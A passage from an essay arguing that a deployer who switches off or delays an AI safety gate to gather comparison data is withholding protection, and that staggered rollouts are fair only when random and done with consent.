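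Switching the gate off to create the same data is deliberate withholding. It is worse than a holdout because it lets every action through for everyone. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues give two reasons why even a randomized experiment on moderation is difficult: leaving some users unmoderated exposes others to harmful content, and malicious people could exploit the gaps. Both reasons are stronger when the safeguard is off for everyone. The deployer would also get worse evidence than from a holdout, because it couldn't separate the effect of the outage from the effects of whatever else happened that day.

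Leaving a broken gate off for an extra hour to collect more data is the same choice on a smaller scale. Engineers should restore the gate as soon as they can, and whoever plans to analyse the outage shouldn't help decide when to restore it.

Delaying a rollout is harder to judge because it depends on the reason for the delay. If the deployer can't install the gate for everyone at once, some customers have to wait, and choosing the order at random is fair and makes the rollout a real experiment. Anthropic had a practical reason to stagger its rollout, because administrators needed time to review the change. Once the gate is ready and customers want it, a deployer that keeps it from some of them only to preserve a comparison group is withholding a protection and should ask for their consent.
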